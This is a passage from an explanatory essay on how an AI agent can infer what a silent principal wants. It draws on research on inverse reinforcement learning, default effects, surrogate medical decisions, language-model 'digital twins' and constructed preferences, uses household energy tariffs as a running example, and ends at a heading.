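A sensible explanation, such as that she wants a lower bill but puts things off, needs much more detail because it has to specify how strong each of her biases is and when it operates. In one experiment the paper cites, irrelevant numbers changed what people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's errors would have to get many such details right.

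Armstrong and Mindermann prove that simplicity cannot distinguish a goal from its exact opposite if the programming language can express a few basic operations briefly. Their claim that sensible explanations are longer than absurd ones is a conjecture, which they support with qualitative arguments.

The result is more than a curiosity because common sense rules out only the implausible explanations, such as that a householder reliably picks what she likes least. It doesn't tell us which of the top two rows of the table is correct, because satisfied customers and neglectful ones are both ordinary people.

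### Assumptions that make inference possible

People judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", beliefs about what people tend to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour, which they did not get from observation alone. An agent also needs normative assumptions to infer what someone wants. Several are available, and the evidence for them differs.

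Inferring what people want from their choices usually assumes that they saw the options and compared them reasonably well. This is plausible for someone who has just spent an hour choosing a dishwasher, but it is usually false for renewals, as the Medicare study showed.

The agent could instead make a weaker assumption, that whether she pays attention has little to do with what she wants. It can then ignore the renewals and learn from the times she did choose. The Medicare data give this assumption some support, since people's attention there had little to do with how badly their plan suited them. The assumption would fail if, for example, the householders who enjoy comparing tariffs also care most about money. The agent would then overestimate how much the others care about it.

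The agent can also assume part of the person's goal. The Medicare researchers could treat staying in a bad plan as a mistake because they assumed that patients want the drugs they have been taking. An agent can suppose that a householder would rather pay less, other things being equal. This is a safe guess about nearly everyone, but the agent still doesn't know how much she would pay to avoid washing at night.

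Another approach assumes that the agent knows what kinds of errors a person makes. Armstrong and Mindermann describe work by Evans and colleagues, who modelled people with particular biases, such as giving too much weight to the present, and inferred the bias and the preferences together. This works to the extent that the assumed biases are the right ones. If the agent expects random errors but the person makes the same error every time, the agent will take that error for a preference.

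Finally, the agent may be able to see how she reached a decision as well as what she decided. In an example from the paper, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet. She may want the money and think she has the better hand, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think he has the better hand. Her action is the same either way, but she would have been studying her cards in the first case and Bob in the second.

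The closest thing an agent has to this for a householder is a record that she opened the comparison page, and the agent still has to assume that she was reading it while it was open.

### Reading preferences from the state of the world

Sometimes an agent has no record of past choices and can see only the present state of a house, phone or account. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) proposed that this state is also evidence of what people want, because they have usually arranged it to suit themselves. In the paper's main example, Alice tells a household robot to go to a door and forgets to mention a vase in the way. The vase is intact even though Alice has been moving about the room, so the robot can infer that she has been careful not to break it.

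Their method has five steps.

1. List the goals Alice might have. Each is a set of weights on features of the room, such as the number of broken vases.
2. For each goal, work out how a noisily rational person who had it would have acted over some period before the robot arrived.
3. Add up the probabilities of all the histories that end with the room as it is now. The total is that goal's score, P(present state, given the goal).
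4. Take the goal with the highest score, after allowing for how plausible each goal was to begin with.
5. Combine it with the instruction Alice gave, and act on the sum.

Suppose someone who doesn't care about the vase breaks it on half of her trips across the room, and someone who does care breaks it on one trip in twenty. After ten trips, the chance that it is still intact is 0.5¹⁰, or 0.1%, for the careless person and 0.95¹⁰, or 60%, for the careful one. An intact vase is therefore about 600 times as likely if she cares. The robot learns much less about whether she likes walking on the carpet, because walking on it leaves no mark.

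Shah and colleagues tested the method in a few small simulated worlds. Their robot avoided breaking the vase, and it inferred from two apples in a basket that Alice wanted apples picked, and from a missing battery that she wanted a toy train kept running. With methods that only penalise changes to the surroundings, the robot also avoided breaking the vase but never picked an apple. The researchers had given their algorithm a complete model of how each world worked and a hand-written list of features, and they called these assumptions unrealistic.

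#### When the state reflects neglect

The method assumes that the present state results from Alice pursuing her goals for the whole period. In one experiment, Shah and colleagues set the algorithm to assume that she had been at work for much longer than she had. It still learned what to leave alone, but did worse at learning what she wanted done. It treated two apples after 100 time steps as evidence of a lack of interest in apples, since she could have picked many more. The basket would have held the same two apples if Alice had been too busy or had never noticed the trees.

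The same error occurs when a customer hasn't looked at her tariff for ten years. If she wanted a lower bill and reconsidered every year, she would almost certainly have switched by now, so "wants a lower bill" gets a very low score. An agent using this method concludes that she likes the flat tariff, and it becomes more confident the longer she neglects it.

Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, acknowledge the difficulty with the example of Bob, whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it. The mess does not show how clean he would like the room to be. They also suggest that an agent should look for things the person has put effort into. A vase stays intact in a busy room only if people keep avoiding it, and a vegetable bed stays free of weeds only if somebody pulls them up. An agent could therefore ask whether anything it finds would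 look the same if nobody had cared about it. A flat tariff would, because keeping it takes no effort, and so would an overflowing inbox.

An agent can also make the opposite mistake of acting as though a person does not care about something because it has no evidence that they do, even after it has realised that they never considered the matter. In one of the 2019 experiments, the vase stood well away from any route Alice would have taken. The algorithm gave broken vases a weight close to zero, which was reasonable given the evidence, since Alice had never needed to avoid this vase. The robot then walked straight through it.

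When the researchers made the algorithm uncertain about where Alice had started, some of her possible routes passed close to the vase, so the robot avoided it. An agent should be similarly careful when it knows that a householder has never seen the other tariff. It has no evidence about her preference, so it shouldn't assume she is indifferent.

#### What came after the vase

The 2019 method had to consider every possible history, which is practical only in a tiny world. Lindner and colleagues replaced that search with a learned model that works backwards from the present to a plausible past. Their algorithm then simulates forwards from that past and adjusts its guess at the person's goal until the actions it inferred match what someone with that goal would do. In simulations of moving robots, it could sometimes recover a skill from a single snapshot, such as how a two-legged "cheetah" balances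 on its front leg. The snapshots all came from software already trained to perform the skill, so the tests did not include situations caused by neglect.

With language models, researchers can infer preferences from a user's edits, which offer richer evidence than a snapshot of their surroundings. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, had a model write emails and summaries, compare its drafts with the user's edited versions, and describe what the user seemed to prefer. For each new draft, the system looked up the descriptions from the most similar earlier situations. Its drafts needed less editing than those from the comparison methods, although GPT-4 simulated the users.

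Edits are good evidence because a person who changes a sentence has read it. The user can also read and correct the description of their preferences, which isn't possible when those preferences are stored only in a model's weights. But a user who accepts every draft unread makes no edits, so the system couldn't distinguish that user from one who liked every word.

### Past choices compared with written instructions

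If people do pay attention, their choices can be more informative than their own account of what they want. The economists Keaton Ellis and Wanying Huang tested this in *Should I State or Should I Show?* with American adults recruited online. Each participant made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries, then had to spend at least a minute writing instructions for an AI agent that would choose between similar lotteries for her. Her bonus could depend on an agent's choices, so she had a reason to write clear instructions. Finally, she made 13 new choices herself, without knowing that the researchers would use them to grade the agents.

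The researchers left out people who had written nothing useful or had pasted in text, which left 267. For each remaining person, they set up two agents based on Claude Opus 4.5, one with the person's 13 choices and one with the person's instructions. They also tried several variations.

| What the prediction was based on | Share of later choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| No information about the person | 65% |
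| Two of her easy choices | 68% |
| Her written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from her 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |
| A standard economic model fitted to her 13 choices | 75% |

The three-point gap between choices and instructions is small but statistically clear. It seems to come from how people write, because instructions written by Claude did about as well as the choices. Claude's instructions were more than six times as long as the participants' and used words like "expected" and "value" far more often.

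Guessing at random would give 50%, and the best agent beat that by 24 points. Claude's general idea of how people choose accounts for 15 of those points, as the top row shows. Knowing the person's own choices added the other nine, and knowing her instructions instead added six.

Two choices were enough to match the written instructions when the questions were harder ones with no obvious answer, or were designed to reveal well-known departures from economists' standard theory of risk. Two answers to easy questions, where one lottery was plainly better or worth much more on average, were not enough. An agent can learn about someone from a choice only if people differ in what they would choose. It learns almost nothing about a householder who buys the cheaper of two identical kettles, but it learns a good deal if she pays £80 more for a quiet dishwasher.

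Choices were the better guide for 46% of participants and instructions for 28%. For the rest, the two were equally good. The advantage of choices was about six points larger among people who departed from standard theory in all four ways the researchers looked for than among those who departed in none. Perhaps people with more complicated preferences find them harder to put into words.

Participants could not tell which method suited them. When one agent was better and they had to pick one to choose for them, 56% picked the better one, which is not significantly different from chance. Most had picked the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, but their expectations were wrong. So if an agent asks its principal whether she would rather describe what she wants or let it look at her records, it shouldn't assume that the method she prefers will work better.

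When agents had both kinds of evidence and the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the written instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. Two agents with the same information about a person could therefore choose differently for her.

These results apply to people who were paying attention. Participants had passed a comprehension quiz, and they chose between two lotteries shown on screen with a summary of the odds. An observer could safely assume that they had considered both options, so the 74% accuracy is not evidence that an agent can learn preferences from what a principal merely let happen.

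### Two tests of unstated wants

*Inferring the Unspoken*, by Xu, Yang and colleagues, introduces Preference-based Planning, a benchmark that tests whether agents can act on unstated preferences in simulated homes, offices and shops. It contains 290 preferences, such as storing perishable food in the fridge or washing fruit before cutting it. In each test, the model gets three demonstrations of how someone behaves, then a vague instruction, such as "prepare an apple", in a new place. It has to work out which habit applies and plan accordingly.

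The main experiments covered rules about where things go and how to handle them, and rules about the order of tasks. GPT-5.5 received written logs of the demonstrations, while Gemini 3.1 Pro received video frames.

| Model and type of preference | Named it correctly with demonstrations | Named it correctly without them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, placement and handling | 92% | 82% |
| GPT-5.5, order of tasks | 78% | 19% |
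| Gemini 3.1 Pro, placement and handling | 63% | 32% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, order of tasks | 52% | 14% |

GPT-5.5 scored 82% on placement and handling using common sense, without any information about the person, and the demonstrations added ten points. The demonstrations added almost sixty points on the order of tasks, because common sense is little help in predicting whether someone tidies before she eats. A high score therefore doesn't prove that an agent has learned anything about its principal. Testing this requires running the agent again without the evidence about her, as both this benchmark and the lottery experiment did.

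Xu and colleagues conclude that finding the preference is the main difficulty and that planning is comparatively easy. They measured planning errors by counting the changes needed to turn the model's plan into the correct one. For placement and handling, where the correct plan averaged about 16 steps, GPT-5.5's plans needed 6.1 changes when it planned directly from the demonstrations. That fell to 2.4 when it first had to put the preference into words, and to 0.1 when the researchers told it the preference.

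The conclusion holds less well for the order of tasks, where the same three figures were 21.9, 12.5 and 9.8 in plans of about 36 steps. Most of the error that remained after the model wrote out the preference would have remained even if the model had been given the correct preference.

Stating the preference first also helps a silent principal, because she or someone else could check the statement. But the benchmark is easier than real life. Its demonstrations come from simulated people with labelled preferences, and the researchers give the model the relevant demonstrations. A household agent would have to find them among years of records, which would include many choices that don't reflect the person's preferences, such as eating an apple unwashed because she was late for work.

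*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tests agents in 205 scenarios on a simulated iPhone. Each starts with a simple request but has further requirements that the agent can discover by exploring the phone. In one, a user wants to connect a colleague's AirPods so that they can each wear one earbud and listen to a podcast. The agent should also switch on mono audio, so that each earbud plays the whole sound, and centre the left–right balance, which is set far to one side. An agent that treated the existing balance as a preference would fail. The agent then has to make sure the podcast is still playing, because changing the audio setting pauses it.

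GPT-5.2 Pro, the best of 16 models when the paper came out, met every requirement in 48.3% of scenarios. On average, it met 73% of the requirements in a scenario. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter examined 156 partly successful runs by various models and found three common faults: agents acted without looking around first, turned on a feature but not the settings it depended on, and changed settings without checking whether the change should be temporary.

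Labelbox's *Implicit intelligence* (2026), a later ranking from the company where the two researchers work, has 30 entries, some of which are the same model at different levels of reasoning effort. Claude Opus 4.6 leads with 53.2%. The newer Claude Opus 4.7 scored 45.9%, but the difference may not mean much because the margins of error are almost seven points. DeepSeek R1 scored 22.4% in the paper and 34.6% in the ranking, which is another reason not to read much into small gaps.

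The research group Epoch AI dates Opus 4.7 to April 2026, so we can infer little from these scores about the stronger models released since. One hint that the problem persists comes from Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a test of legal work in which agents have to figure out what a client actually needs. GPT-6.2 Astra leads it with 41.4%, but that score also depends on legal skill.

The Implicit Intelligence scores do not measure how often assistants fail in ordinary use. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept a scenario only if at least one leading model failed it and at least one passed. The agents also could not ask the user anything, and a single question would have prevented some of the failures.

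A limit that matters more for people who never state their preferences is that the test measures only whether an agent knows what almost anyone would want. Reviewers had to agree unanimously on each scenario, and they checked that its requirements reflected shared expectations and not one author's quirks. Without knowing a particular householder, they could not agree on how she feels about doing her washing at night.

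Evidence from a user's surroundings can be uncertain. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to delete old interview recordings to free up space. Four of the six recordings are past a 90-day limit, but two of those four are attached to unfinished tasks in the Reminders app. Labelbox reports that Gemini 3 Flash checked the reminders and deleted only the other two, while GPT-5.2 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which score much higher overall, deleted all four. The benchmark treats an unfinished reminder as a sign that the user still needs the file. On a real phone, it might equally be a task she gave up on months ago, though keeping the two files unnecessarily would harm her far less than deleting them by mistake.

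## Predicting a silent person from other people

An agent that knows little about its principal can look at what other people did when they faced the same decision. But it learns most from people who made a choice, and a silent principal hasn't made one. If people who choose tend to have different preferences than people who stay silent, the agent will keep making the same mistake about silent people, however much data it has.

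In *Revealed-preference analysis with framing effects*, Goldin and Reck (2020) worked out what an observer can learn in this situation by comparing two groups who had the same options but different defaults.

### What choosers reveal about everyone else

Suppose an employer offers a pension plan. When new staff have to opt in, 30% enrol. When the employer enrols everyone and lets them opt out, 80% stay in. Goldin and Reck call a person consistent if she would end up with the same option under either rule. Each employee joins under only one rule, so nobody can see directly who is consistent, but four assumptions are enough to work out how many employees are.

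1. The default does not change what people want. This would fail if employees took automatic enrolment as advice and came to want a pension because of it.
2. The two groups of employees are alike except for the default they faced.
3. A person who would choose the same option under both defaults prefers that option.
4. The default only pulls people towards itself, so nobody would sign up under the opt-in rule but leave under the opt-out rule.

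The 30% who signed up under the opt-in rule went against the default. The fourth assumption implies that they would also have stayed in under the opt-out rule, so 30% of employees enrol under either rule. By the same reasoning, the 20% who left under the opt-out rule would not enrol under either rule. The remaining 50% follow the default.

Half of the employees are therefore consistent, and 30 ÷ 50, or 60%, of that half prefer to enrol. Among all employees, the share who prefer to enrol is

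0.30 + 0.50 × *q*,

where *q* is the share of default-followers who would prefer to enrol. The data put no limit on *q*, so the answer could be anywhere from 30% to 80%. The range is exactly as wide as the group that follows the default, so choosers reveal least where default effects are strongest.

An agent acting for one employee has the same problem. Suppose she joined under the opt-out rule and did nothing. Of every 80 people in that position, 30 are enrolled because they want the pension and 50 because it is the default. If *q* is the share of those 50 who also want it, the chance that she wants it is (30 + 50*q*) ÷ 80, which lies between 37.5% and 100%. If she joined under the opt-in rule and did nothing, the chance lies between 0% and 71%.

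Many agents will have even less evidence, because they see choices under only one default. If energy contracts renew on a flat tariff and 10% of similar households switch to a time-of-use tariff, the share who prefer the time-of-use tariff could be anywhere from 10% to 100%.

The fourth assumption matters because some people may refuse whatever a company signs them up for, even though they would have signed up if left alone. If there are enough of them, the share of employees who prefer to enrol could be anywhere from 10% to 100%.

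### Narrowing the range

An observer can narrow the range only by assuming something about the people who follow the default, or by getting some of them to choose. In a 2018 version of their paper, Goldin and Reck tried several assumptions on data from the American company that Madrian and Shea studied. They calculated from the enrolment rates under the two rules that 63.2% of employees were consistent and that 77.7% of those preferred to enrol.

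| Assumption about the default-followers | Share of them who prefer to enrol | Share of all employees who prefer to enrol |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0–100% | 49.1–85.9% |
| They are no keener on enrolling than the consistent employees | 0–77.7% | 49.1–77.7% |
| They want the same as consistent employees of the same pay, age, sex and race | 70.9% | 75.0% |
| They follow the default because they have little at stake | 56.1% | 69.2% |
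| They want the same as the consistent employees | 77.7% | 77.7% |

The assumption in the bottom row is the simplest, and an agent makes it whenever it treats choosers as typical. That assumption was probably wrong here. Employees earning over $50,000 were about 40 percentage points more likely to be consistent than those earning under $20,000. Among consistent employees, the higher earners were also about 41 points more likely to prefer enrolling. An agent that learned from the choosers would have drawn disproportionately on better-paid people and overestimated how much everyone else wanted a pension.

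Among employees under 30 who earned less than $20,000, most consistent choosers preferred not to enroll in the pension. This may have been sensible, because employees could keep the employer's contributions only if they stayed at the firm for two years. Across groups, the estimated preference for enrolling closely tracked the share of people still at the firm after two years. But present bias may also have led some of these young, low-paid employees to refuse a pension under either rule. If so, the third assumption fails and their choices do not show what they wanted.

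People who choose are sometimes more representative. In the Medicare data, whether people paid attention was mostly unrelated to who they were or what was at stake, so those who chose were probably closer to a fair sample of everyone.

An observer can also change how many people choose without changing what they want, for example by simplifying a form. Goldin and Reck give invented figures for a website that asks customers for permission to use their data. At first, 40% allow it when they have to opt in and 65% when they have to opt out, so 40% always allow it, 35% never do, and 25% follow the default. Under conditions that help people choose, the figures are 45% and 50%, so 45% always allow it and 50% never do. Of the 20% of customers who now choose instead of following the default, a quarter want to allow it, compared with 53% of the original choosers. A company that runs household agents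 could similarly send a clear reminder to a random half of its silent customers. Those who then chose would be better evidence about the rest than customers who had always chosen, though some people would ignore any reminder.

### How well relatives predict patients' wishes

Doctors have long had to work out what silent people want. When an unconscious patient has left no instructions, most American states direct doctors to a surrogate, usually a relative. Under a legal standard called substituted judgment, the surrogate is supposed to decide as the patient would have. An agent can usually ask a silent householder what they want, which is impossible with an unconscious patient.

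Researchers test surrogates by asking a patient and her relative separately about the same hypothetical scenarios. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), a review by Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, covered 16 such studies with 2,595 pairs. Surrogates predicted the patient's answer correctly about 68% of the time. Surrogates the patients had picked were no more accurate than those the law would have assigned.

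*Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a 2024 review, found a similar median agreement of 71% in studies of scenarios involving dementia and other cognitive impairment. Evidence is mixed on whether talking beforehand helps. The 2006 review found no benefit, but two older studies in the dementia review found that surrogates did better after a discussion. According to *I Wish I Knew*, a 2025 study of older couples, earlier research suggests that discussion mainly makes surrogates less likely to answer that they don't know. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that relatives could not entirely put aside their own wishes.

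Whether 68% is good depends on how much patients' answers vary. If 90% of patients want a treatment, someone who has never met them can be right 90% of the time by always guessing yes. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios*, a study of 200 pairs, lets us compare relatives' accuracy with that of this kind of guess.

| Choice in the scenario | Relatives' accuracy | Accuracy of always guessing the more common answer | Patients with the less common answer whom relatives predicted correctly |
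|---|---|---|---|
| A clot-dissolving drug or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% | 1 of 5 |
| A procedure to remove the clot or the drug | 87% | 90.5% | 2 of 19 |
| A randomised trial or the drug | 74% | 78.5% | 9 of 43 |

The relatives did slightly worse each time than simply guessing the more common answer, and they missed most of the patients who wanted something unusual. Guessing the more common answer misses all of those patients, and someone first has to find out which answer that is.

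Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, tested a rule based on surveys of the American public. The rule predicts that a patient would want life-saving treatment if she had at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and would otherwise refuse it. It uses no information about the patient except her prognosis. The rule was right in 78.5% of cases, and surrogates were right in 78.4% of the same cases. These scenarios were easier than average, but one might still have expected close relatives to do better than a rule based on surveys.

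### Preference predictors for patients

In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a more refined version, the patient preference predictor. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, a 2026 paper on digital tools for such decisions, they wanted to survey many people about hypothetical treatments and record their age, religion, education and other characteristics. A statistical model would then estimate what an unconscious patient with similar characteristics would want.

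*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used data on 1,811 Swiss participants to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. One model used demographic data, one used information likely to be in health records, and one used richer personal information. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners, and the best was right 70.6% of the time. How impressive that is depends on how many participants wanted resuscitation. If 65% did, for example, always predicting yes would be right 65% of the time.

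Patients' changes of mind also limit how accurate any predictor can be. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their end-of-life preferences unpredictably.

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes training a language model on the patient's own emails, medical records, past treatment decisions and similar material, so that its prediction draws on evidence about her as well as about people like her. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), Earp and colleagues say they have not yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype.

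Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that a model trained on a patient's writing to predict her preferences would be little help. If the patient's emails reveal what she wanted, her family should read them, because a trained model loses the date, the context and whether she was joking. If they don't, the model relies on patterns in the general population and presents the result in her voice. Marchegiani would instead use AI to find the patient's relevant statements and show them word for word.

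This argument leaves out indirect evidence, which can be useful without being conclusive. In the lottery experiment described earlier, 13 past choices improved the agent's predictions, although none was a choice it had to predict. But Marchegiani is right that a family could not tell from a fluent answer how much of it came from the patient. A householder would have the same trouble with an agent that told her what she would have wanted.

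### Simulating one person with a language model

Researchers have tested simulated individuals, or "digital twins", much more widely on survey questions than on medical ones. They give a language model a profile of a real person, ask it to answer new questions as that person would, and compare its answers with the person's own.

Early results looked good. Park and colleagues interviewed about 1,000 people for two hours each and gave the interviews to language models. The models reproduced people's answers to a long-running American social survey 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later. This figure is the ratio of the model's accuracy to the person's own, so a model that is right 68% of the time about someone who gives the same answer 80% of the time scores 85% (*Synthetic Personalities*, 2026). *Twin-2K-500* (2025), which built profiles from people's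 answers to more than 500 questions, reported an accuracy of 72% and a ratio of 88%.

Neither figure shows how much the information about the person helped. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited people from the Twin-2K-500 sample to take part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, and gave the model varying amounts of information about each person.

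| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, with no model | 62.9% | 0.00 |
| Nothing | 73.4% | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 74.6% | 0.15 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 74.8% | 0.20 |

Accuracy here measures how close a predicted answer is to the person's real one, so a prediction one point off on a seven-point scale scores 83%. The correlation measures how well the model tells people apart on the same question. The 500 answers raised the correlation to 0.20, which is still low, and their effect on accuracy was too small to distinguish from chance. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) reports a similar result from another analysis of the same sample, with 76.5% accuracy from demographics alone and 75.7% with the person's 500 answers.

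Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, compared simulations with a simpler method, predicting that everyone will give the average answer of the other participants. The average did better in all four datasets, by 1.1 to 2.9 points. On the Twin-2K-500 data, it reached 92.6% of people's own consistency, while the language model reached 89.0%. Much of the model's apparent success therefore came from predicting what people in general say. But an agent can use the average only if it has real people's answers to the same question. Without them, a language model may be the best available guide to what most people would say.

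Careless answering does not fully explain the low scores. Participants in Twin-2K-500 answered some questions twice, about four weeks apart, and 61% of the variation in how far their answers differed from the average was stable. Nearly all of that stable part was specific to the question, as when someone likes jazz more than most people do and coriander less. The model recovered about a tenth of this question-specific part, whereas the person's earlier answer to the same question recovered 58%.

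This helps explain why 13 lottery choices were useful when 500 survey answers added so little. The lottery choices involved the same kind of decision the agent had to predict. An agent choosing a tariff would probably learn more from when a householder runs her washing machine than from a long personality test.

The benefit of interviews is harder to judge. Peng and colleagues point out that Park's interview data are not public, so others can't check how closely the test questions resembled what people had already discussed. Switching or retraining models did not help much in these studies. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were no better at telling people apart than the older GPT-4.1, and Ahn and colleagues found that two models recovered less of the question-specific part after extra training on human answers. Newer models may do better, but they would still have to guess at anything the profile leaves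 out.

#### People whom the simulations represent badly

Peng and colleagues found that the twins' answers varied less than people's answers on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On a scale of 0 to 100, a twin built from a person's 500 answers gave answers that were on average 25 points away from that person's, but only 13 points away from those of a twin that knew just the person's demographics. Twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views.

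The twins' answers were also more favourable to technology than those of the people they represented. For example, the answers were more accepting of algorithms in hiring and rated targeted advertising as less intrusive. If an agent used such a twin to predict whether a householder would mind the agent choosing her tariff, it would probably underestimate how much she would mind.

In medicine, these errors could lead to deaths. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) notes that Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have orders against resuscitation, and that medical records often contain little about what marginalised patients want. A predictor trained mainly on white patients could wrongly conclude that a Black patient would refuse resuscitation. Adding race to the model might reduce such errors on average, but the model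 would then be wrong about Black patients who don't share their group's most common view. In interviews for *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported the idea of such tools, but bias against minority groups was among the main worries.

People with unusual tastes are likely to lose out repeatedly, because their preferences differ from most people's in many decisions. Reusens, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory*, suggest that shopping agents could also make purchases more uniform, since models handle uncommon preferences badly and many agents run on similar models. Their paper is conceptual, and they say the effect on whole markets remains underexplored.

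### Should an agent treat someone as an average?

Some critics of patient preference predictors would object even if the predictions were accurate. Earp and colleagues describe a strict view on which a decision made for someone should rest only on the reasons, values and evidence that she used or would have used herself. Being 70 and well educated may help predict that a woman would refuse a ventilator, but it is not her reason for refusing one. People can also care about how others decide for them, so a patient might prefer to have her husband decide even if he would guess wrong and an algorithm would guess right.

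Defenders reply that the alternative is often a worse guess. Earp and colleagues argue that no method can be certain when nobody can ask the patient, so doctors should compare the available methods and use the best approximation. Relatives know the patient as an individual, yet they have predicted patients' choices no better than a rule based on opinion polls. An agent that ignores what similar households chose still isn't treating a householder as an individual, because it has to fall back on something else, such as a default that a supplier set for all its customers or a language model's general prediction of what people like.

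I think the defenders are right about accuracy. But their reply doesn't address the objection of a patient who cares who decides, and it is weaker for a silent householder because the agent can usually ask her. The agent can still use other people's choices to decide what to suggest, and it can tell her that most similar households who tried the new tariff kept it. It should not record those households' choice in its memory as her preference.

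## When the person has no settled preference

An agent can infer a householder's preference from her past choices or other people's choices only if she has a preference, and she may not. If she has never considered how much she would mind doing her washing at night, she will have to work out an answer when the agent asks. Psychologists have found that such answers depend partly on how the question is asked.

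### How the question changes the answer

Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, describes an experiment that he and Sarah Lichtenstein ran on the floor of the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas. They offered people pairs of bets, played with chips worth 25 cents each. One pair was:

- a safer bet, with an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24;
- a long shot, with a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5.

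The two bets, a safer one and a long shot, are each worth 9 chips on average. Each person first chose which one to play and later named the lowest price at which she would sell each. About half chose the safer bet, but 87% of those people put a higher price on the long shot. They seemed to prefer the safer bet when choosing and the long shot when setting prices. Someone who stands by both answers can lose money indefinitely. A trader can sell her the long shot at her own high price, let her swap it for the safer bet, buy that back at her lower price, and start again.

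According to Slovic, these reversals happen because people set a price by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it too little for the odds, but focus more on the chance of winning when they choose. In a later experiment, reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were items such as cinema passes and restaurant dinners, which are harder to match to a price in dollars.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding. They used real incentives and controlled for 13 possible flaws, but got the same reversals. Other economists eventually eliminated the reversals in experimental markets with repeated trades, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. So people can learn to be consistent, but a householder who picks a tariff once a year gets little practice.

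The effect also appears outside gambling. When people chose between two road-safety programmes, 67% picked the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other groups saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled in the value that would make the two equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4% would have picked the programme that saved more lives.

Something similar could happen with the tariff. To exclude risk, suppose the agent offers the householder a certain saving of £100 a year if she moves her washing to the night, and she says no. A week later it asks how far her bill would have to fall to make night-time washing worth it, and she says £40. Her refusal implies that she would need more than £100 to switch, but her second answer implies that £40 is enough.

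In a later book also called *The Construction of Preference*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2006) ask in what sense preferences exist if people rank the same options differently depending on how they are asked. Armstrong and Mindermann's problem was that behaviour alone cannot reveal what someone wants, but here the person may have no settled preference for the agent to discover. If the agent averaged her two answers, it would get a figure that she has never endorsed.

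Slovic limits this claim to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgery.

### Recovering what she would choose without mistakes

One response is to treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and work out what the person would choose without them. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised nudging, say they want to "make choosers better off, as judged by themselves". Their standard is what people would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. An agent following them would ask what the person would pick if she had read everything and thought it through.

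Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that inferring what a person would prefer without errors assumes a perfectly rational person inside the real one, whose wishes are distorted by a faulty psychological shell. In their example, Joe takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front of the counter. Suppose he had extraordinary intelligence, memory and willpower, but the same tastes. He would know exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but logic alone would not determine how to weigh one against the other. If his reasons leave the choice open, he makes no error by taking whichever is in front, so removing his errors does not reveal a hidden preference for fruit.

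The same difficulty arises with the householder's £40 and £100. An agent trying to correct her mistake first has to decide which answer was the mistake, and better reasoning may not settle it. Infante and colleagues accept, however, that some errors are clear. If energy suppliers sell the same product at different prices, we can fairly assume customers would rather pay less for a given quantity.

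Sunstein's reply to this criticism, as paraphrased in Sugden's *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, is that people's errors are so obvious and harmful that policymakers needn't wait for a definition of error. That is persuasive for the Medicare members who lost nearly a third of their drug spending in badly fitting plans, but much weaker for someone who may or may not mind a late wash.

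Others defend the approach without assuming an inner agent. Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, argues that it can rest on structural rationality, the requirement that a person's preferences fit together. On this view, consistency is a standard for her preferences to meet, so the approach doesn't depend on finding consistent preferences already inside her.

Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, grants that people ought to have consistent preferences but denies that this determines which preferences they should have. Someone looking for a flat may not have decided how much commuting she would accept for a view of open country. Rationality may require her to decide, but several answers would meet that requirement, and until she chooses one there may be no fact about which flat is better for her.

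Anyone who decides for her what she prefers is likely to use their own values. Thoma points out that writers on nudging tend to assume people really want the healthier snack, and that one method for correcting risky choices treats people as neutral about risk. An agent could easily do the same with the tariff. Switching has an expected gain of £100 a year, but that figure counts a 20% chance of losing £100 as only a £20 deduction. A householder who hates unexpected bills might give that possible loss much more weight, and an agent that switches her because of the average has chosen an attitude to risk for her.

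#### A more cautious version

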